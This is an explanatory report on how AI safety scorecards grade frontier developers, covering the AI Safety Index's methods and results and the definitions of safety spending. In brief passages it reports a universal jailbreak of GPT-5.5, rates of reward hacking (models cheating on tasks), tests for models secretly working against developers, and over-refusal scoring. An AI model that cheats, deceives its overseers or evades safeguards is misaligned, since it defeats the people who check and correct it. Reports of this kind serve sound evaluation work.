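# Comparing frontier AI labs on safety spending, culture and transparency, and the limits of graded scorecards

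## What AI safety scorecards are and who publishes them

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that scores several AI developers on a common set of safety criteria. Non-profit organisations, university groups and commercial testing firms all produce them. Some give each company a letter grade, while others give a percentage, a ranking or a table of test results. One of the most widely reported is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, asks outside experts to grade companies from A to F.

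These scorecards cover frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A model is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data and then sells or gives away, often as a chatbot. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes frontier AI as "the most advanced AI models and systems". Most lists of frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they differ on which other companies to include.

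Outsiders care how carefully these companies work because the companies have warned that their models may soon help a novice develop a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Yet internal test results, staffing and the reasons for releasing a model are mostly confidential, and the developer alone decides when a model is safe enough to sell. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the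 broken state of government evals* (2026).

UK AISI argues for outside checks because an evaluator without a stake in the product can verify a company's claims and choose which risks to examine. Such evaluators are still few, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about their science and independence. A scorecard publisher needs less from a company than an inspector does, because it can work from public documents or buy access to the model like any other customer. It can do this for every company at once.

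### The steps behind every scorecard

The publisher chooses the companies and the indicators (the individual items it judges companies on, such as whether they publish a whistleblowing policy), collects evidence, scores it, combines the scores and publishes the result. Each step involves a choice that can change which company ranks first.

Even the list of companies to rate is open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute rates nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Only five companies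 are on both lists, so rating companies with frameworks means rating a largely different group from the best-known developers.

The evidence for scorecards comes from public documents, questionnaires that companies may not answer, and tests that the publisher runs itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), for example, records which version of a new model outside testers saw, which threats they looked for and how free they were to speak. One entry notes that evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, and that the company wrote its own summary of the main results. A yes-or-no answer on whether outsiders tested the model would leave out these details.

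Scores can follow a rule, such as a computer's count of how often a model refused a request, or rest on judgement, such as a professor's decision that a file merits a C. The publisher gives each score a weight, which sets how much it counts in the total, and combines them into a composite score. The published result covers conduct only up to a certain date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 edition on 3 June, so a reader in December sees conduct that is at least six months old.

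### Companies, documents and models

AI safety scorecards may rate quite different things. The AI Safety Index rates a company's practices: what it tests, how it governs itself, and what its leaders say and do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well a company's written safety policy, called a safety framework, deals with risk. METR found that these frameworks commonly name capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commit the company to testing whether its models are getting close to them.

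A framework is easily confused with a system card, the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* explains that the framework contains the rules for a decision, while the system card gathers the test results for a release. A company can have a strong framework but publish system cards with little detail, or the reverse.

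A third group of scorecards tests how models behave rather than assessing companies or their documents. *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models for buyers, introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. The firm gives each model harmful and harmless requests of the same type, then measures the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The composite score is a weighted mean of the two rates that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

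In a simple weighted average with invented weights, refusing harmful requests might count for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 66% of harmless ones would score 66 + 22 = 88. A model that refuses 90% and answers 84% would score 60 + 28 = 88. A hospital worried about misuse and a school tired of needless refusals would choose differently between them. One of the index's five evaluations builds on Scale AI's *Fortress*, which has more than 1,000 expert-written prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI reports a risk score and an over-refusal score separately, and ranks models by the risk score alone.

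Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns. It covers areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern, and the firm developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft. That isn't improper, but it means companies that make and sell models helped decide what the test would cover.

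The method also tests open-weight and closed models differently. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run or modify it. Artificial Analysis runs these models on its own machines without safety filters, but tests closed models through the developer's own service, filters included. The firm reasons that a determined wrongdoer would encounter each kind this way. That reasoning is sound, since Transformer notes that guardrails are trivial to remove from open-weight models and that no one can recall a model after release. Still, a low score for an open-weight model partly reflects the decision to publish it. The score is therefore less useful to a buyer who plans to run the model behind a good filter than to an official worried about misuse.

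When models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, safe behaviour involves more than refusing bad requests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents and that open-weight ones fare worst. The tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security firm Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 78 reports on single models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

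One of the two Google models cheated more than twice as often as the other, though their reports are dated only six days apart, so a company rating that gave Google a single figure would not describe both. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, but this also prevents readers from checking the test. The firm also has dealings with the companies it measures, as the Future of Life Institute lists it among the outside testers in its 2025 evidence.

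An invented company, Larkfield, shows how much the three kinds of rating can disagree. It has a long safety framework with numerical thresholds and a named officer who can stop a release, and a rater of documents gives it top marks. When a rival announces a launch date, Larkfield's managers release their own model a week before the biological tests finish. Two safety researchers resign under agreements that forbid them to criticise the company, and a panel that grades practices marks Larkfield down to a D. The model still comes near the top of a table of model tests, refusing 98 of every 100 harmful requests because the engineers placed a strict filter in front of it. Larkfield then publishes the model's parameters, but the filter stays on the company's servers. When a tester runs the model without it, the refusal rate falls to 60%, even though the safety framework is unchanged.

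Real cases are similar but less extreme. For example, Alibaba Cloud has published no safety framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it with stronger test results than expected.

### Inputs, processes, disclosure and outcomes

Ratings also differ in how close their evidence comes to actual harm. The evidence may cover inputs, processes, disclosure or outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff and computing power a company devotes to safety. Processes are how it uses them, including tests, policies and rules on who may stop a release. Disclosure is what it tells the public about both. Outcomes are the harm its systems cause or its precautions prevent.

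Safety spending is an input, and transparency is a matter of disclosure. Safety culture belongs with processes, though it appears in no policy document. It consists of the shared priorities and habits that determine how people in a company treat risk when safety conflicts with other goals. Larkfield's officer had the power to stop the release, but whether she used it depended on the company's culture.

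A company may spend heavily on tests that miss the danger, or run good tests and not disclose them. The system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model did not mention any safety tests before release. As Transformer observes, DeepSeek may have run such tests and chosen not to share them, and outsiders have no way to know. The disclosure was poor, but a rater who also gives DeepSeek a zero for testing is assuming, perhaps reasonably, that the company neglected it.

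Raters could compare companies by the harm their AI systems cause, but nobody measures that harm well. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), cites the AI Incident Database, whose human editors collect cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers incidents from the news by an automated process and counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Counts that depend so much on who collects them are a weak basis for ranking companies, and a developer with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a million even if its models are safer. The catastrophes that worry many raters most have not happened, so they cannot be counted. Raters therefore rely on inputs, processes and disclosure, and on model tests,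 which observe behaviour in a laboratory but don't show how much harm follows outside it.

### From 2023 to 2026

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led count of what developers disclose about their models, was the first of these scorecards, published in October 2023. Stanford HAI reports that its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies' safety practices, but he no longer maintains it. The same year, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, which gave SaferAI and others a growing number of documents to rate.

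By then there were many tests of models, but they were hard to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. In November 2024 they ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute dates its first AI Safety Index, which covered six companies, to the same month. It published further editions in July and December 2025.

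In February 2026, academics from Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere released an AI Agent Index that rated products. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information on outside testing. Many of these products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish more safety information in their system cards, so a product can lack a safety report even when its underlying model has a long one.

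The latest AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies, followed in July 2026. On 29 July, the research organisation FAR.AI began ranking models by what it costs to break their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The Artificial Analysis index and the press report on Gray Swan's tracker came out a day apart at the end of the year. Over three years, new scorecards have shifted their focus from what companies disclose towards how models behave under attack, and commercial firms have joined the universities and non-profit organisations that published the first ones.

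### Who reads them

Policymakers want to know whether companies keep their voluntary promises and which companies fall below an acceptable minimum. A ranking is of limited use to them, since even the top-ranked company may need regulating. Comparing the promises with legal duties helps more, and METR's survey of frameworks refers to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53.

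Artificial Analysis has customers in mind when it says its index should help people choose models for their own uses. A bank that needs a chatbot for its website, for example, will care about needless refusals and data leaks, and little about the developer's plans for superhuman AI.

People considering a job at a frontier developer want to know about its culture, meaning whether staff can object to a release and what happens to those who do. Culture is the hardest part of a scorecard to observe from outside. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire partly to learn about their whistleblower protections.

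Journalists want a clear result and a ranking. The summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) said in one sentence that Anthropic ranked first and that the whole industry failed. Both can be true, since the first claim compares the companies with each other and the second judges the industry as a whole. But a reader who remembers only that Anthropic came first may think better of it than the graders did.

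Investors are the newest audience for these scorecards. Anthropic went public in late 2026 (Zvi, *AI #195*). Shareholders would like to know how likely a costly accident, a lawsuit or a forced pause in training is over the next few years, but none of the scorecards estimates this.

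## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

Seven outside experts award the grades in the AI Safety Index, but much of the result depends on earlier work by staff at the Future of Life Institute. The staff choose the companies and indicators, collect the evidence and arrange it in grading sheets for each of six domains. Each expert then gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain. The Summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as current in early December, covered nine companies and 37 indicators.

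The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on the companies, because competition may otherwise reward profit over safety. The experts are volunteers, according to the Institute, and most are university researchers in machine learning or AI governance. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

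### Choosing the companies and indicators

To pick the companies, the staff looked at the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. They also considered which developers kept investing in frontier systems, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, entered the Index for the first time. DeepSeek stayed in for one more edition although it had no model near the top of the rankings at the time. The company that comes last in the Index is therefore last only among the nine the Institute chose to grade, and a developer left out could have a worse record.

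The 37 indicators fall unevenly into the six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
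| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and whistleblowing record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

Much of the Index's material comes from other organisations. SaferAI supplied the indicators for Safety Frameworks and shared its evidence, and AI Lab Watch had already tracked the companies' safety research. The benchmark results come from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and the TrustLLM research project. The Institute's own panel did all the scoring, but when the panel and SaferAI agree about a company's framework, their judgements are partly based on the same evidence.

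### What the survey adds

To fill gaps in the public documents, the Institute e-mailed the companies a survey on 20 April. The survey's stated length is 35 questions, but its table of contents accounts for only 34: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. In this edition, the Institute also asked about each outside tester's ties to the developer, such as payment, a role in the developer's governance or dependence on its business.

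A survey can reveal facts that a system card omits. OpenAI answered that it offers to pay all its outside testers, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was the first time xAI had not responded since the Index began. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies also took part in the previous edition.

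Answering the survey counts in a company's favour, since participation is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. However, the benefit is hard to see in the letter grades. Z.ai answered and got a D in Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't answer. Z.ai also told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while the sheet has "No public mention" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. All four received an F in Risk Assessment.

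### One indicator from evidence to grade

The Human Uplift Trials indicator, in the Risk Assessment domain, illustrates the process. An uplift trial tests whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Researchers might ask two groups to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with the model's help and one with only the internet, and compare the results. The Institute looks for controlled designs, relevant experts, realistic tasks and published methods, and prefers trials of models without their safety filters.

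The Future of Life Institute filled in a column for each company's flagship model. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.7 with expert attackers, long tasks and knowledge questions, but had run no uplift trial on it. It had run two on the earlier Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a virus. The institute's staff found no trial for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none in the system card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, an outside laboratory, Panoplia, had run a randomised trial with earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet. The entries for the other six companies are "Not Mentioned".

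Because the focus is on current flagship models, a company that releases models every few months must repeat the trial each time or leave a gap on the sheet, even if the new model differs little from one it has already tested. The Panoplia trial also appears elsewhere in the domain, among Google DeepMind's tests for biological and chemical dangers, and a reviewer could reasonably count it once, twice or not at all.

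Reviewers read the uplift sheet alongside the domain's five other indicators and give each company one letter grade covering all six, with an optional comment. To keep grading consistent, the Institute gave reviewers a description of each letter, set out here by topic with the original wording in quotation marks. "Elicitation" means the techniques testers use to draw out everything a model can do.

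| Grade | Quality of the assessments | Outside review | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Comprehensive, state-of-the-art", with strong validity and reproducibility | Strong "independent review" | "No serious harm potential" |
| B | "Robust", with good validity and elicitation | "Limited external review" | "Well-controlled" |
| C | "Partial", with "uneven validity or elicitation" | "Little external input" | "Mostly controlled" |
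| D | "Fragmented", with weak validity and elicitation | "No external review" | "Poorly controlled" |
| F | "No credible assessment" | Not specified | "Uncontrolled" |

A company can fit several rows of the grading scale at once. The sheet on independent review of companies' own safety evaluations is empty for all nine companies, which points towards a D, but a long and careful system card might deserve a B. The scale has no rule for combining the two. Reviewers must also judge whether serious harms are under control, although the domain is supposed to cover how well companies look for them.

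One reviewer called the lack of uplift trials for the flagship models "a big threat vector". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still received a C+ for Risk Assessment, while Meta received a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. Readers can't tell how much the missing trials lowered the grades, or whether Anthropic got any credit for its earlier trials.

### From letters to an overall score

The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the US grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3. A company's score in each domain is the average of all the grades it received in that domain. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores, and the Institute converts that score back into a letter.

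Suppose four reviewers give an invented company a B, B-, C+ and C for governance. Their average is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 4 = 2.5, which is a C+ because the cut-offs are 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. If the company's other domain scores are 2.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.2 and 2.9, its overall score is 13.6 ÷ 6, or about 2.27, just below the cut-off for a C+.

The Institute assigns reviewers by expertise, so their number varies by domain. One reviewer's change from a C to a B raises a domain's score by a third of a point if it has three reviewers, but by only a seventh if it has seven. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't say how many people graded each domain, so readers can't tell which domains had the fewest reviewers.

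The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most. This lets an expert ignore a trivial difference or give heavy weight to a dangerous omission. But two reviewers who agree on every fact can still give different grades because they weigh the indicators differently.

Because the domains have equal weights, an indicator counts for less when its domain has more of them. If a reviewer treats all the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four in Governance and Accountability is worth 1/24 of the total, or about 4.2%, and each of the ten in Information Sharing is worth 1/60, or about 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's score, more than the four safety benchmarks together (7.4%). This weight follows from how the Institute grouped the indicators. The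 Institute gives no argument for it, though it may think whistleblowing deserves that much.

### The grades and the reviewers' reasons

The table gives the July 2026 results, with the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for comparison.

| Company | Grade | Score | Dec. 2025 score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
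|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
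| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its tables but as a C+ in its text. A C is correct, because the cut-off for a C+ is 2.3.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead mainly because they test more and publish more about their tests. All three describe tests for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests for whether a model could do AI research on its own or secretly work against its developer. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and a full description of how the model should behave.

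Their grades fall well short of an A partly because reviewers doubted that the safety frameworks would be binding. The frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds for action, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it's unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Reviewers also objected to weakened promises to pause development, which are the main focus of Axios' report on the Index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

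Existential Safety, where six companies received an F, lowered every company's average. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that might escape human control. They rated these three above the rest mostly for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A developer might find a dangerous tendency and still be unable to remove it.

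Meta improved because it published a more detailed framework and ran more tests. Its D- for Current Harms reflects reports that sexual chatbots were available to minors and a jury's finding that Meta had misled consumers about child safety, which led to $375 million in penalties. The Institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark model on any of the four safety benchmarks, so reviewers had less evidence about Meta's model than about its rivals' models.

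Reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The company also received an F for Current Harms after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok averaged 0.87 out of 1 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, the same as Gemini's listed score, so the F came from events outside testing and is a good example of what human judgement can add to test scores.

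Relying on judgement also allowed the panel to treat similar conduct differently. The Institute added military use as an indicator this year and recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on it. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements" and a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain.

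Reviewers mostly had little to read on the lowest-graded companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for dedicated safety teams.

### Comparing the editions

The first of the Index's four editions graded six companies in late 2024. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic ranked first with a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) received a D+ or lower. By December 2025 the Index had grown to eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+, and kept that grade in July 2026.

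The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two to Current Harms, on serious incidents and military use, so the indicators in the other five domains were unchanged. The panel was largely the same, with Robert Trager of Oxford as a new member.

A lower grade doesn't prove that a company got worse. In Risk Assessment, where the indicators were identical, six of the eight companies graded both times received a lower letter. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from a D to an F. The companies may have tested their new models less thoroughly, as Anthropic's missing uplift trial suggests. The reviewers may also have become stricter, or different people may have graded the domain. An A also requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the standard rises as evaluations improve. Individual grades are confidential,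 so outsiders can't check the trend by comparing only the reviewers who served both times.

A change in rank is even weaker evidence of a real change, because some companies had almost equal scores. In the scores the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, xAI was fourth with 1.17 and Meta was sixth with 1.10. Meta then gained 0.22 points, enough to pass both xAI and Z.ai even if neither had moved. Google DeepMind could have gained the same amount and remained third. xAI's fall is more convincing evidence of a real change, because the company lost nearly half its score, got lower letter grades in four domains and stopped answering the survey.

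Comparisons with 2024 are rougher because the Index has changed more since then. Meta's rise from an F to a D+ fits the reviewers' account that the company now publishes more about its risks, but the two grades can't measure how much it has improved. For the same reason, the rise in the top grade from a C to a C+ is only weak evidence of progress.

### Open-weight developers

Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, told AFP that the report's framework doesn't suit how it develops AI, according to the agency's story on NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that he was "very disappointed" to see Mistral come last and that the Institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer.

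Some indicators work against open-weight developers. One measures whether a company prevents customers from training the safety measures out of its model, which is hard once the parameters are public. The sheet accordingly lists Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released their best models without protection against tampering. System prompts are another awkward case, because whoever runs a downloaded model writes its system prompt. Publishing a model's parameters also lets outsiders study it closely, but companies get no credit for this under any of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

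The Index's privacy indicator favours models that users can run on their own machines, so the Index isn't wholly one-sided. Its retraining indicator measures a real danger, which is no smaller when a developer wants to publish its models openly. Mistral's complaint may explain part of the gap between it and the leaders, but it's a poor explanation for five Fs, because most of Mistral's other failings have little to do with openness. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, adopt a whistleblowing policy, invite outsiders to test a model before release and answer a survey. Mistral also came last of the eight companies with results on all four sets of safety benchmarks, including HELM Safety, where it scored 0.67.

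The ranking doesn't divide neatly into open and closed developers either. Krishan (2026) noted in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the top four are American companies with closed models, but both Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, warned him against reading too much into this. xAI, which is also American and closed, failed along with DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud publishes smaller models but keeps its best one closed, and it scored almost the same as Z.ai, which publishes its best. Tegmark told Krishan that the top three might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on it longest, but declined to guess which. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

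### Chinese companies

The three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have a stronger case that the Index suits them poorly, although AFP's story in NDTV includes no reply from any of them. That version also swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai in the ranking, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Of the three, only Z.ai took part in the survey.

The Institute acknowledges that comparing American and Chinese companies fairly is challenging. American companies often make voluntary safety promises, while Chinese ones tend to follow laws, official standards and drafts of upcoming government requirements. Many of the Institute's indicators depend on the sort of public document that American companies produce, and three of the ten in Information Sharing concern commitments made at an international summit in Seoul and through the G7 and the European Union, neither of which includes China.

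The Institute gives reviewers a section on Chinese regulation, with a summary for each domain. The section covers which rules are binding, which standards are nominally voluntary but hard to ignore, and how draft rules can affect companies before they take effect. Companies that break the binding rules can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service or removal from app stores. The Institute says its grading scales use "absolute performance standards", which are the same for every company regardless of size or country.

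This approach works well where Chinese law regulates what an indicator measures. China requires companies to label AI-generated content, so all three Chinese companies get credit on the watermarking sheet, while the staff found no watermarking at Anthropic. If anything, the credit is generous, because it is based on the legal duty and official enforcement rather than on tests of each company's labels.

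Chinese companies have much less of a legal excuse when it comes to the most serious risks. The Institute found no binding national rule in China that requires developers to assess the dangers of frontier models. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its rule doesn't apply to the three companies' models because the companies are based elsewhere. A developer could obey every Chinese law and still have nothing to report on uplift trials or independent review. Its F in Risk Assessment would then reflect a real lack of evidence that it had looked for these dangers, but it wouldn't prove that the developer hadn't looked.

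Benchmarks are another source of evidence, and outsiders can run them without relying on a company's paperwork. Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98 on HELM Safety, just above OpenAI's at 0.97 and Anthropic's at 0.96. Z.ai had the highest score, 0.94, on AIR-Bench, a test based on government rules and company policies. Google DeepMind scored 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.87 on HELM Safety, but the HELM figure leaves out a zero on one of the five component tests, which would lower the average to 0.70. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, each received a C- in Current Harms, their best grade in any domain and only one step below Google DeepMind's C.

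Their low overall grades therefore come more from missing documents and processes than from how their models behave in these tests. The grades can still be justified, because refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety, and a company that publishes nothing gives outsiders no reason to trust it. But a D- doesn't mean that Alibaba Cloud's model refuses fewer harmful requests than Google DeepMind's.

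The reviewers still had to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. One described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". They also disagreed about what to do when there was no evidence either way. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all received an F, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

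## What counts as safety spending and how its share is estimated

None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index measures how much a company spends on safety, although this spending seems a natural test of how seriously the company takes the dangers it describes. Safety spending includes staff and computing power as well as money. To compare companies of different sizes, analysts divide safety spending by a stated total, such as all operating costs or research costs alone, and call the result the safety share.

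Frontier developers don't report the share of their spending that goes to safety in their accounts, so outsiders estimate it from job titles, research papers, promises and guesswork. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes that companies track some of the missing quantities, including how researchers divide their time. Anthropic is the easiest company to study because it released a figure for safety computing in September 2026 and published a prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. Most of the hard numbers below are therefore Anthropic's, and its rivals have published little comparable data.

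### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition of safety spending covers research on catastrophic risk. This includes keeping control of very capable systems, detecting models that deceive their developers, and testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A broad definition adds the filters that block harmful requests, security against theft, content moderation, and the training that makes models follow instructions.

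| Activity | Narrow | Broad | Why people dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on deceptive or uncontrollable models | Yes | Yes | Understanding a model better can also help improve it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | The same results show what the model can do for customers |
| Filters on harmful requests | No | Yes | Business customers want them anyway |
| Protecting a model's parameters from theft | No | Yes | The parameters are also the company's most valuable property |
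| Content moderation | No | Yes | Any large online service needs it |
| Training models to follow instructions | No | Yes | It makes the product useful |

The choice between a broad and a narrow definition of safety work can decide whether a company appears to have a safety team. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers, programs that flag harmful text. All of the center's staff count under the broad definition, but perhaps none do under the narrow one.

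The right definition depends on the reader's concern. A parent worried about sexual chatbots cares about moderation, which the narrow definition leaves out. Someone worried about losing control of AI learns little from a broad total made up mostly of moderators' wages. Comparing one company's narrow figure with another's broad one is misleading.

### Dual-purpose work, tests and delays

Dual-purpose work makes a model both safer and more useful or saleable. For example, a model that does what its user asks is easier to control and easier to sell, so someone has to decide whether to count the cost of training it as safety or capability spending. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counts computing power as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally, and calls its safety figure conservative for that reason.

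Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing mainly for safety, 10% for work that serves safety and capability equally, and 84% mainly for capability. The same allocation gives a safety share of 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if the company counts half of the dual-purpose work as safety, and 16% if it counts all of it. The rule also doesn't specify who decides whether a project is mainly about safety, and a researcher seeking computing power may have reasons to describe it either way.

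One could instead exclude any work the company would pay for if it cared only about sales. This would rule out most moderation and much of the work on filters. But outsiders can't observe motives, and a company would get less credit for the same work if its customers demanded it.

Computing power used to test for catastrophic risks counts as safety spending under the narrow definition. The amount needed depends on how thorough the tests are. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it tested versions of GPT-5.5 trained to be helpful without refusing, but did no extra training to make them better at dangerous tasks. It had done such training, in biology and hacking, for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which outsiders can retrain. Two companies that both report testing for biological risk may therefore have used quite different amounts of computing power.

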